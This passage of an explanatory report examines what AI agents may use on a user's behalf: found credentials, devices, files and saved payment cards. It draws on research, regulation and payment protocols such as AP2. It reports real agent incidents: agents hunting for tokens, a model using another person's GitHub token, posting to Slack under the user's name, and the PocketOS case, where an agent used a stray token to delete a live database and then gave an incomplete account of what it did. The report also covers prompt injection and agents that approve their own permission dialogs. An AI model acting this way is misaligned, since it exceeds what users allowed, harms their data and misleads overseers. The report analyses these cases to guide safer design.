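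Credentials are harder to sort than accounts. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes how coding agents inherit whatever keys are in a developer's environment, and notes that anyone who holds such a key can use it from any machine for anything it permits. These keys are common: the paper cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools and data, in which 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. An agent may not be able to tell from a working key what the owner meant it for, so a designer has to go by how the agent got it.

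If Anna gives the agent a password and tells it to make a booking with it, the agent may do so. Her permission covers only this use, not keeping a copy of the password or moving it elsewhere, and ends with the task. Anthropic's incident log describes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. The agent exceeded its permission by uploading the token, whether or not it logged in anywhere with it, because anyone able to read the copy could have acted as the engineer.

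Other credentials are stored for repeated use, like the rail password in Anna's browser. The agent may use one of these through the program that stores it, for tasks that program normally does. Anthropic's default rules for its reviewer are similar. They allow standard credential flows but block an agent from scanning credential stores for usable tokens. Letting the browser fill in the rail password on the rail site is a standard flow. Opening the browser's password store to see what else is there would be a scan, even if the agent then used the same password.

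An agent may also come across credentials. After a login error, one agent in Anthropic's log systematically searched configuration files and environment variables (settings that programs inherit when they start) for other tokens. Anthropic's rules block this because such tokens could be meant for a different task.

The Opus 4.6 system card adds two cases from inside Anthropic. In one, a user asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, where it was not logged in. It found a misplaced access token on an internal system and used it, though it was aware that the token belonged to someone else. In the other, the model needed to search the company's knowledge base but had no tool for doing so. It found a token for Slack, the workplace chat service, and used it to post a question to a bot in a public channel from its user's account. Anthropic had deliberately given that agent broad permissions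 on the computer, but those permissions don't cover speaking for the user, which is what a public post under the user's name does.

Such incidents seem to have been uncommon. Anthropic ran a monitoring model over about a tenth of the actions in internal use and found this kind of token-gathering only occasionally.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an agent used a token it had found to delete the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the events on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

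The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. During routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. That required a Railway token, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume turned out to hold the live database and its backups.

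Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. He writes that he did not know it could also delete volumes and would never have stored it if he had. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind Railway issues. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) also describes a long-lived, account-wide token found on a developer's machine.

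The two sides disagree about whether Crane could have made a safer token. He writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that this choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. As described, these limits restrict where a token works but not which operations it can perform there, so a token made for the live system's domains might still have been able to delete its database.

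The news coverage is weaker evidence about the token. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, takes its account of the deletion from Crane's post and at one point wrongly calls Cursor a Railway product. It does establish that Railway recovered the data, which Crane confirmed. It also quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, describing an AI "granted a fully permission API token", although by Railway's own account nobody had granted the agent that token. Railway's servers received a valid token and ran the command regardless, as they would have for any automated script.

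When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied, in the text he quotes, that it had guessed, run a destructive command nobody had requested, and not read the documentation. It didn't mention using a token meant for something else. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but the omission matters because leaving that token alone would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent had guessed about the volume. The same model had been more cautious than its predecessor about wiping data volumes in Anthropic's tests, so general caution about deletion does not replace a rule about which credentials an agent may use.

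### Should an agent use a credential it finds?

There is a reasonable case for the agent to use the key. The user wants the task done, and the key is hers to use without asking anyone. The agent already runs with her access to her files, and programmers often put keys in configuration files so that software can use them. An agent that stops at every login error is much less useful on a long job, and many of those errors mean only that a session has expired.

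But a user may own a key without having meant it for the agent's task. Crane owned his token and wanted the staging work done, but he had issued the token for something else. An agent also can't be sure who owns a key. The GitHub token in Anthropic's offices belonged to another user, and a token in an old file on Anna's laptop could belong to her employer. Agents may also find it hard to tell what a key gives access to. If Crane didn't know what his own token could do, an agent that found it in an unrelated file was unlikely to know either.

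A failed login may mean that an employer has closed the account or a service has blocked the agent. It may equally mean that the session has expired, and the agent often can't tell which. In either case, the agent should tell the user that the login failed and let her sign in again, instead of trying another credential, which could bypass a deliberate decision to withdraw access. She can then quickly restore access that lapsed by accident, or find out that someone withdrew it.

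The point about configuration files is correct, but it only supports using a key that someone put in a program's own configuration. When that key fails, an ordinary program reports an error instead of searching other programs' files for a replacement. Criminals can also exploit an agent that is willing to search those files. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a software package for programmers, used AI tools already installed on victims' machines to search for secrets. The attack collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines.

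An agent should not search for credentials. If it happens to find one, it should not use it unless the user tells it to use that credential for the task and has the right to share it. If the credential is in a file the agent had good reason to open, the agent can mention that the file contains one, without copying or repeating it. This rule will sometimes leave a job unfinished overnight, but continuing can do more harm. PocketOS's customers spent a Saturday morning without their booking records because an agent kept going.

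### Accounts and services that the agent opens itself

An agent can also gain new access during a task. It may have to register with a site to buy a ticket, or rent a server for a programming job. It then holds a login or key that did not exist when the user wrote the request.

Zhu and Wang argue that approving a purchase or sign-up does not settle what the new credential may be used for. They call the missing decision the "post-fulfillment activation gap". In their main example, an agent is allowed to spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only computing instance. The transaction passes every check because the amount is within the limit, the payment is valid and the delivery receipt matches the order. But the provider returns an administrator credential that lets the agent act on outside networks, a power that nobody considered.

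Zhu and Wang prove that a more careful check on the transaction would not help. If two orders have identical records but one returns a read-only login and the other an administrator login, a checker that sees only the records must approve both or reject both. It will either let the administrator login through or block the harmless one, so someone has to examine the login that was returned.

A spending limit fails for similar reasons. If a user allows one active worker (a helper process or agent), the agent could enrol four free ones under four different names without spending anything. It could also buy a service and get a refund, which restores its budget, but keep its access because the credential still works.

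The proposed remedy separates getting a resource from being able to use it. The agent proposes an acquisition, the system reserves the cost, and the order goes out. The new resource goes into quarantine, and the system uses the provider's own records to work out what it can do. The system then decides whether to activate it, taking into account everything already active. The agent receives a reference to the credential, never the raw credential itself, and a separate broker checks each use. Some cloud companies already apply part of this idea. Amazon's cloud service, for example, treats permission to start a machine separately from permission to give that machine a particular role.

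Zhu and Wang tested their model on sequences of events they had prepared themselves, without using live commercial services. It accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Their safety proofs assume that every new resource passes through the broker and that the provider supplies trustworthy evidence of what it can do. An ordinary shopping site with a registration form is unlikely to meet either condition, so an everyday agent needs a simpler version of the rule.

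Suppose the cheapest train ticket to Leeds is on a site that requires an account, and Anna doesn't have one. Registering would mean accepting terms in her name, and the account would outlast the trip, perhaps with her travel history in it. Her request doesn't imply permission to register if her existing rail account will do. If no other seller has a suitable train, the agent should ask before registering and tell her what the account would contain. Her agreement would let the agent create the account and buy this ticket, but not use the account for next month's trip or to sign in to other sites. If she later cancels the journey, the account will stay open after the refund, so the agent should remind her that it exists.

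### Anna's mailbox, calendar, rail login and old token

The agent may use the user's rail login without asking, under the exception for single-purpose accounts. It may make the booking and read her railcard details and seat preferences. If the site rejects the saved password, the agent should stop and tell her, because resetting the password would change the account and require opening her mailbox to get the link.

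The agent should stay out of the mailbox, which it can reach only because a browser session is open. Anna can supply the meeting's start time herself, so the agent doesn't need to look for the invitation there. The rail site may email a login code to check that the account holder is present. Anna should enter the code, because an agent that fetched it would defeat the check. If the tickets arrive only by email, the agent can ask to open that one message. It should not write to the meeting's organiser, even to pass on her arrival time.

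The agent should also not use Anna's work calendar unless her employer has agreed. It can ask her for the start time and whether she wants a return ticket in the same message. If her employer has connected the calendar to the agent for scheduling, the agent may read Thursday's entry without asking. It still should not accept the invitation or add the journey, because accepting would send the organiser a reply and colleagues might see the journey.

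The agent should not use the old token, even if the calendar has signed Anna out, and it has no reason to open the file that contains it. Using the token would bypass her employer's login with a credential whose owner and permissions the agent doesn't know. Asking Anna for permission would not make this much safer, since she may know as little about what the token can do as Crane knew about his.

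## Files, cameras, microphones and other devices

The printer and webcam on Anna's laptop have no login, so the rules for accounts don't settle whether her agent may use them. The operating system, such as Windows or macOS, controls access to devices and to the files on the laptop. Phone makers have spent years working out how to let apps use a camera or a location for some purposes but not others, and researchers have studied how well their methods worked.

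### How operating systems ask for permission

A program installed on a traditional desktop computer could usually use whatever the user could. Phones are stricter. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions at installation, and the user had to accept them all or do without the app. The iPhone instead showed a prompt the first time an app tried to use something sensitive, such as the user's location, and Android adopted this method in 2015. The phone then applies the user's answer to later requests until the user changes it in the settings.

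Both systems later added one-time grants, which expire soon after the user stops using the app. They also show a coloured mark on the screen while an app is using the camera or microphone, and many laptops have a small light beside the webcam for the same purpose. These indicators can't prevent an unwanted recording, and they help only if someone is looking at the device and knows what they mean.

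### What phone users noticed and what they wanted

Few people read the lists of permissions that Android showed when they installed an app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to permissions during installation, and 42% of the laboratory group didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey group correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. The researchers also made a mistake, discovering only after they had written a question about the camera permission that any app could view or edit the photo library without permission. Still, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe a time when the list had put them off an app.

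Asking for permission on first use gives people more context, because they can see what they were doing when the app asked. But their answer also covers later requests, which they may not notice. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people modified phones for a week and logged 27 million requests for protected resources. About 75% of the requests came when the user had no visible sign that the app was running. The GPS icon was little help, appearing for 0.04% of location requests, because apps mostly worked out the location by other means, such as nearby Wi-Fi networks.

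At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had used a sensitive permission. Participants would have blocked 35% of these requests, and in about half of those cases they thought the app didn't need the access to do its job. One said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." Someone might reasonably let an app use their location while they look at a map, then be surprised that the app keeps using it after they put the phone away. Asking every time would have been impractical, since apps made a sensitive request roughly every 20 seconds.

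A larger study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017), followed 131 people for an average of 32 days. Their phones periodically asked whether they would have allowed something an app had just done, and they would have blocked 60% of these requests. Reusing each person's first answer would have matched their decisions 84% of the time, compared with only 25% for permission at installation. A model that also used the circumstances and the person's earlier decisions matched them at least 95% of the time.

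These phones ran versions of Android that are long out of date, and people may be quicker to say they would block a request when they don't have to live with an app that stops working. Even so, the 84% means that about one request in six went against the user's wishes, on devices that made thousands of requests a day.

### When pressing a button is the permission

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) describes another approach, which avoids the need to ask because a person who presses a camera button has already shown that they want a photo. The operating system supplies the button, and the app only chooses where to put it. When the user presses it, the system takes one picture and passes it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it can't use that permission later, when the camera may be pointing at something else.

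How long access lasts depends on what the user does. Taking a photo requires access once, while recording a video requires it until the user presses stop. The researchers suggest that apps may never need more than one-time access to a printer. Only about 5% of the Android apps they examined needed permanent access to anything of this kind.

Pressing the button is consent by conduct, like Mary O'Brien holding out her arm, but the system must ensure that the press is real. It therefore stops apps from covering or disguising the button, and ignores presses until the button has been fully visible for at least 200 milliseconds. It also prevents any app from generating fake clicks or keystrokes for another.

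*User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* (2017) argues against tying each use of a protected resource to a button, because apps use these resources too often and many legitimate uses don't begin with the user. An overnight backup is one example. As a compromise, the study suggests that apps may not need to ask separately for resources that people mostly use interactively, but that background use requires its own authorisation.

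### What changes when the app is an agent

Phones grant permissions by app. This works tolerably well when an app does one thing, because someone who lets a map app use their location has a fair idea of why the app will need it again. But an agent is a single app whose purpose changes with every task. If Anna lets it use the webcam on Monday to photograph a receipt, a system that remembers her answer will also let it use the webcam on Wednesday while it books a train. Users' first answers would probably fit an agent's later requests less often than the 84% measured for phone apps, though these studies didn't test agents.

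One-time grants don't suit always-on agents well either, because they expire when the user leaves the app, and such an agent does much of its work while the user is busy elsewhere. People in the phone studies were more willing to allow a request when they could see the app that made it, and users often can't see an agent when it makes a request.

Pressing the camera button counts as permission on the assumption that the user pressed it, but an agent that operates the screen can press it too. If the operating system can't distinguish the agent's clicks from Anna's, the agent can grant itself permission this way. It could also approve a dialog requesting camera access, which the model may treat as another obstacle to finishing the task. The harness should stop the agent from clicking on permission dialogs, and the operating system should accept an answer only from a physical keyboard, mouse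 or touchscreen. Windows already does something similar with its administrator prompts, which by default appear on a separate screen that ordinary programs can't click.

Anna's request can partly replace the button. Roesner and colleagues allow for spoken commands, so a user who says "Take a picture" grants permission for one photo. A harness could likewise treat "Print the tickets" as permission for one print job. Only words that Anna herself addressed to the agent count, so an email telling the agent to turn on the camera grants nothing. This approach also works best when she names the action, because a model has to interpret whatever she writes, whereas the 2012 design only had to recognize fixed phrases.

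### Windows agent accounts and the six folders

On Windows, Microsoft gives the agent its own account on the computer. The user can then share files with it as they would with a family member or coworker who uses the same machine, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025).

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a feature in preview versions of Windows 11 that gives AI agents their own account. The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for every user of the computer. Windows then creates the agent's account and an agent workspace, a separate session with its own desktop where the agent can click and type while the user keeps working. This separation keeps the agent's actions distinguishable from the user's.

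An agent in the workspace can request access to six personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user has three choices for each agent.

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Allow always | The agent can use the six folders whenever it needs to |
| Ask every time | Windows asks the user when the agent needs the folders |
| Never allow | Windows refuses the agent's requests |

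The choice covers all six folders or none, as the news site Windows Latest pointed out in December 2025. Its writer wanted to give some agents permanent access to Documents while making others ask. The site also noted that the pop-up offered "Not now" instead of "Never allow". Connectors, which let an agent use programs such as File Explorer and System Settings, have separate permissions.

These choices are too coarse for Anna's task. The agent only needs somewhere to save one file, but access to the folders includes both reading and writing, so "Allow always" would also let it read or alter her tax records and family photos. "Ask every time" lets her decide when the agent gets access, but once she agrees, it can still open everything in those folders. Agent accounts can also open any folder that every signed-in user can open, so on a family computer the agent may reach a shared folder without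 asking anyone.

Attaching a file to the request is a better way to give permission. Microsoft (2025) lets users of Copilot Actions, an agent that uses the workspace, attach a file or folder when they describe the task. Picking the file shows which one the user meant, much as pressing the camera button shows that the user meant to take a photo. If a task creates new files, as Anna's does, the agent can keep them in its own folder. It may change or delete the files it made there, but it should ask before deleting any of hers, since she may have no other copy.

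Microsoft has since added finer controls, mainly for developers and companies. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported in October that Microsoft's execution containers, a kind of sandbox, had become generally available. *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026) explains that a developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations an agent may use, and that the agent can't add to the list. Companies could also stop an agent from changing data partway through a task but let it keep reading, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026). The list of permitted files can be much narrower than six folders, but someone like Anna depends on the agent's developer to write a sensible one.

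Keeping the agent's clicks off the user's screen has taken longer. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes containers that separate an agent from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices, partly to prevent faked input. The first release was planned to support only non-interactive sessions, which seems to exclude agents that click through a desktop.

### Macs, phones and homes

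On a Mac, the broadest permission for files is Full Disk Access, which can expose messages and browsing history as well as documents. Bell (2026) reported in *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* that Apple warned about giving AI agents this permission at the start of October 2026 and planned stricter controls. Apple was adding them by mid-November, according to Dent (2026) in *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*. In December, Bonnett (2026) wrote in *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access* that more and more agent tools were requesting the permission, which Apple strongly advises against granting. An agent that needs Full Disk Access to print a train ticket is badly designed, and Anna should refuse to grant it.

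Android and iOS still attach camera, microphone and location permissions to the app, so an assistant given the microphone for one task can also use it for the next. Home assistants tend to have looser controls. A household usually links its lights, heating and locks to the assistant once, and then anyone who can speak to it may be able to operate them. Some assistants require a spoken code before unlocking a door, which protects the household only if the agent doesn't know the code.

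### Sorting devices by what they do

Sorting devices by what they do is more useful for judging how much harm a mistake would cause, because the operating system's categories don't show this.

| Kind of device | What a mistake can cause | What the agent may do on the strength of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Output, such as a printer or speaker | Wasted paper, or private text that other people see or hear | Produce the output that the task calls for |
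| Sensing, such as a camera, microphone or location service | A disclosure that nobody can take back, sometimes about other people | Nothing, unless the user asks for the photo, recording or reading |
| Physical effect, such as a lock, heating or a vehicle | Injury, theft, or someone shut out of their home | Only the action the user names, on the device they name |

What an agent does with output devices, such as printers and speakers, is mostly easy to undo. If the agent prints the wrong page, Anna can throw it away. But she can't undo it if other people have already seen or heard something private. A speaker may read a private message aloud to a room full of people, and a shared printer may leave her booking in a tray for colleagues to find.

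A photo or recording may go straight to the company that runs the model, and deleting the local copy doesn't undo that, so sensing can do harm even though it changes nothing in the room. When a task requires sensing, the permission should cover only one photo, one location reading, or a recording with a clear end, as in Roesner and colleagues' design. Continuous camera access for a task that needs one picture would be overstepping, even if the agent never looked at the other images.

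When a device has a physical effect, being able to reverse a command is a poor guide to whether an agent may give it without asking. An agent can lock a door again seconds after opening it, but a burglar may already be inside. Turning the heating back up doesn't help someone who has spent a winter's day in a cold house. If Anna's agent controlled her heating, it might turn the heating off on Thursday to save her money while she is in Leeds, even though her family may be at home. She hasn't asked for that, and the agent shouldn't do it. The agent should also get her confirmation just before it unlocks a door or moves a car, even if she has already told it to, because doing so may no longer be safe.

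### The other people in the room

As with the family's shared drive, Anna's approval isn't enough when a camera or microphone picks up other people.

In some places the law requires the other people in a conversation to agree to a recording. Section 632 of California's Penal Code makes it an offence to record a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. If Anna's agent joined a call with a colleague in California and recorded it to take notes, her approval would cover only her own side. A conversation doesn't count as confidential if the participants could reasonably expect someone to record it, which is one reason to announce a recording at the start and let people leave or object.

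California's rule often wouldn't apply to Anna, because she is in England and many other American states require the consent of only one party. An agent would still do better to follow the rule everywhere, because it may not know where each caller is and asking everyone takes a few seconds. The statute covers conversations, so it wouldn't apply to a photo of Anna's kitchen, but her brother might object just as strongly to appearing in one.

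### Anna's printer and webcam

If Anna tells the agent to print her tickets, it may use her usual printer without asking. It should print one copy of the tickets, without the receipt or six pages of terms and conditions. If the printer is offline, the agent should tell her instead of connecting to another one it finds on the network.

If her laptop were set to print at the office, however, the agent should ask where to print the tickets, because colleagues could see them or they could end up in a building she won't visit before Thursday. If the rail company accepts the ticket only on a phone, the agent should also check with her, since a printed copy might leave her without a valid ticket at the barrier.

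The agent shouldn't use the webcam or ask to use it, because nothing in the booking requires a picture. It also shouldn't turn on the laptop's location service to find her departure station. The laptop's location today doesn't show where she will be on Thursday morning, and she can name the station when she replies with the meeting's start time.

A new request from Anna could change whether the agent may use the webcam. If she wants to add a railcard by holding it up to the camera, the agent may take one photo of it once she says she is ready, preferably with nobody else in view. If the rail site wants a live image of her face to confirm her identity, she should do that herself, for the same reason that she should enter a login code herself. If the meeting moves online, the agent may offer to open the video call, but Anna should switch on the camera and microphone herself.

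## Payment methods

The last items on Anna's list are her two saved payment cards. Suppose one is a debit card, which takes money straight from her bank account, and the other is a credit card. She has told the agent when her meeting starts and that she wants a return ticket, but she hasn't mentioned a price or either card.

### Whether the agent may use a saved card at all

Anna's request implies a purchase, since she can't travel without a ticket. A human assistant would probably have implied authority to buy one at a reasonable price. Paying is necessary for the task and usual for tasks of this kind, so the answers to two of the five questions about implied permission favour letting the agent pay.

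Whether she would object is harder to answer, because it depends on the amount. A fully flexible return ticket can cost several times as much as a ticket for one particular train, but the cheaper ticket is usually non-refundable, so the agent could waste her money by choosing either.

An agent can't tell from Anna's saved cards whether it may use them without asking. She saved them to avoid retyping the numbers, which suggests that she expected to buy more train tickets, but not that she expected software to decide how much to spend. The agent also can't tell from the saved details which card she wants to use for a work trip.

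By default, the agent may choose a train and fill the basket, but it should ask before it pays. It can pay without asking if Anna has already set a card and a limit for train tickets, or if she has knowingly accepted similar purchases on the same card. Some products are stricter. The agent in Google's Chrome, for example, asks the user to confirm a purchase.

The agent needs to ask Anna only one question about payment, and it can ask early, along with the one about her meeting. If her answer sets clear limits, the agent can finish the purchase while she does something else. She then doesn't have to handle the checkout herself, which some users might find the most annoying part of the job.

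### What a usable grant specifies

A user who says "Buy the ticket with my card" gives the agent permission to spend, but leaves it to guess most of the six terms that a usable permission includes.

| Term | What can go wrong without it | Anna's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The agent pays an unfamiliar reseller | The rail company where she has an account |
| Item | The agent buys extras or a different class of ticket | One standard return to Leeds for Thursday, on any of three suitable trains |
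| Ceiling, including fees | Charges at the checkout push up the price | £120 in total |
| Payment method | The agent charges the wrong account | Her credit card |
| Expiry | The agent buys after her plans have changed | 6 p.m. on Wednesday |
| Number of purchases | The agent buys a second ticket after an error | One |

The agent can propose all six terms, so Anna only has to accept or correct them. It should state the ceiling as the most that can leave her account, because a limit on the fare alone would exclude booking and card fees.

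Zhu and Wang's examples of free sign-ups and refunds showed that a spending ceiling can't replace the other terms. If Anna cancels her ticket and gets a refund, the agent shouldn't treat the refund as permission to buy another ticket.

### Who bears the loss in the United States

Two federal rules largely determine how much an American consumer loses when someone else misuses a payment method. Regulation E covers debit cards and bank accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both with official comments.

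According to the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized under Regulation E if "a person other than the consumer" initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an access device (a card, code or other way into the account). Under an official comment, if a family member or co-worker with such a device exceeds the authority given, the consumer is fully liable for the transfers unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer make them.

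The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits a consumer's loss from unauthorized transfers to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it, and generally to $500 if she reports it later. She can lose more if an unauthorized transfer appears on her statement and she doesn't report it for over 60 days. But if she lends a co-worker her debit card for a $100 ticket and he buys a $900 one, the transfer doesn't count as unauthorized, so these limits don't apply and she bears the whole cost.

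Under Regulation Z, a credit cardholder's liability depends on whether the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* leaves that question to state or other applicable law. If the person had no such authority, the cardholder generally owes at most $50. A cardholder who gives her card to someone who exceeds their authority is liable for the transactions until she notifies the card issuer, much as with a debit card.

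Apparent authority matters here because a seller usually sees only that the card works. In *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB* (1995), a cardholder lent a card to Ms. Garrett for a limited purpose, and she used it for more than that. Nobody argued that she had actual or implied authority for the extra charges, so the court had to consider whether she had apparent authority.

Under the statute quoted in that case, as under Regulation E, a use counts as unauthorized only if the consumer gets no benefit from it. That makes it difficult to recover the cost of an ordinary mistake by an overeager agent. For example, if the agent buys a first-class ticket to Leeds instead of a standard one, the user still benefits from the purchase because they can travel on the ticket.

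### When the payer is a piece of software

Neither definition mentions AI agents. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, so the software itself can't be the "person other than the consumer". There seem to be three ways to apply the rule to an agent that overspends:

- The agent is the consumer's tool, so she made the payment herself. In that case it wasn't unauthorized, however far the agent strayed from her request. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Perplexity's agent under the hacking statute, but it didn't decide anything about payments.
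- The company that provides the agent made the payment, with a card that the consumer had given it. She is liable until she tells the bank to stop accepting that company's transfers.
- The company made the payment with a card that she never gave it, such as one that the agent found in her browser. The payment is probably unauthorized, and the limits on her loss apply.

Nothing in the definitions or comments establishes which of these readings is correct. Under the first two, though, a user who has connected her card to an agent pays for the excess. She can prevent further losses under the second reading by telling the bank, but under the first she may have to disconnect the agent or cancel the card.

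Suppose an attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent buy him a gift card. For debit cards, Regulation E's comments treat a transfer as unauthorized if the person who initiated it obtained the access device through fraud or robbery, but this attacker never obtained the user's card. For credit cards, the comment on Regulation Z also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, which describes him better. An American who lets an agent pay is therefore probably safer with a credit card than a debit card.

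### European rules on consent and authentication

Under the EU's current payment services directive, PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. When the payer initiates an electronic payment, the bank must usually also carry out strong customer authentication, in which the payer proves her identity in two independent ways, for example with her phone and her fingerprint. For an online payment, the authentication must also be specific to the amount and the payee, which is called dynamic linking. Britain adopted the directive before it left the EU, so the rules for Anna's bank started from the same text, though Britain can now change them.

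These rules suit a purchase that the user approves at the checkout. Anna can see "£116 to the rail company" on her phone and confirm it. The rules are harder to apply if she approves anything up to £120 and goes out, because nobody knows the exact amount when she approves it.

A company might try to avoid this by treating the agent's purchase as a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), which gyms and streaming services use to collect payments while the customer is absent. In *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, Berryman (2026) argues that this won't work under the planned Payment Services Regulation. The Council of the EU adopted its position on the regulation on 29 October 2026, but the regulation isn't in force yet. The Council's text classifies a payment by who triggers it, and a customer who tells an agent to buy something has triggered the payment herself. The customer must also have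 given her mandate to the seller, but when she uses an agent, she normally gives the mandate to the agent.

The one workable option Berryman sees is for the customer to set up a standing mandate directly with the seller, authenticating when she sets it up if she does so remotely. That might suit a monthly rail pass, but it would be a lot of trouble for one trip to Leeds.

In *Agentic Payments* (September 2026), Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, expects limits such as a maximum amount and a list of permitted payment methods to restrict agents in practice. It compares these limits to a direct debit mandate. The bank lists unclear liability among the risks and calls for clear rules on decisions by software whose behaviour is not fully predictable. Agent payments are still a small share of the market, so regulators have some time to write these rules before many people depend on agents.

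### The Agent Payments Protocol

An agent may ignore or misread permission typed into a chat, and neither the seller nor the bank can see it. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, addresses both problems by turning the permission into a mandate, a digitally signed record of what an agent may buy, under what limits and with which payment method. Google announced AP2 in September 2025. It later donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, and released version 0.2 the same day, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

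AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code, not a language model, must check the mandates. The user must also approve them on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, such as one in a banking app or digital wallet.

There are two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers how she pays and goes to the card network, the seller's payment processor, and the wallet or other service that supplies the card. Each can be open or closed.

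| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | Limits on the sellers and items | Approval of one exact basket |
| Payment mandate | Limits on the amount, payee, payment method and date | Approval of one exact amount, to one payee, by one method |

If the user is present, she needs only closed mandates:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the seller signs a record of its contents and price.
2. The agent picks one of the payment methods in the user's wallet.
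3. The trusted surface shows her the basket and the payment. She approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates. Each contains a hash of the seller's record, a short code that would change if anyone altered the basket.
4. The wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the seller, which compares the mandate with the basket and starts the payment.
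6. The seller's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that basket. The seller and the processor then issue signed receipts.

If the user will be absent, she approves limits in advance:

1. The agent tells her what it understands she wants. She approves the limits on the trusted surface, which signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both name the agent's own key, so that another agent can't use them.
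2. She leaves, and the agent looks for a basket that meets the limits.
3. When it finds one, it signs closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones.
4. The wallet checks the payment against her limits on spending, and the seller checks the basket against her limits on items. A limit that the checking software doesn't recognise counts as a failure.
5. If either of them can't confirm that the purchase meets the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final basket herself.

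Keeping the two mandates separate also helps with privacy. The ceiling is in the payment mandate, which the seller may never see, so the seller is less able to raise its price to match it. This protection is weaker if the seller processes its own payments.

The limit on the number of purchases is less secure than the others. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has a receipt rejecting the first attempt, but this is mainly a rule for the agent's own software. The protocol allows wallets, networks and processors to refuse a second purchase and doesn't require them to. The documentation recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the open mandates in its examples last an hour.

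Articles about the first version of AP2 use different names for the mandates. An intent mandate recorded what the user wanted before there was a basket, and roughly corresponds to today's open checkout mandate. A cart mandate recorded her approval of a particular basket, as a closed checkout mandate does now.

### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, a related standard for proving what a user approved. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence for it. The two can work together, but Verifiable Intent doesn't depend on AP2.

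Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, builds the evidence in layers. The company that supplies the card first issues a credential, valid for about a year, that links the user's identity to a key on her device. She uses this key to sign either a final purchase ("immediate" mode) or a set of limits ("autonomous" mode). These modes correspond to AP2's purchases with the user present and absent. In autonomous mode, the agent adds a third layer that records what it bought, signed with its own key and valid for about five minutes.

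The specification distinguishes limits that software can enforce, such as the amount and the payee, from descriptions such as brand, colour and size, which are only informational. A designer should tell users about this distinction. If Anna added "in the quiet coach" to her grant as a description, a payment for a seat in another coach could still pass every check.

Banks may not yet see evidence of what a consumer has authorised an agent to do, because the companies involved in a card payment don't routinely exchange this information. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, the card networks' standards body, was developing a way for those companies to find out.

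### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the signing key approved a particular text and that the text has not changed since. If the agent buys a £140 ticket under a £120 mandate, Anna can show that the purchase exceeded her limit and that the wallet should have refused it. A seller can show that a customer approved the exact basket she now disputes.

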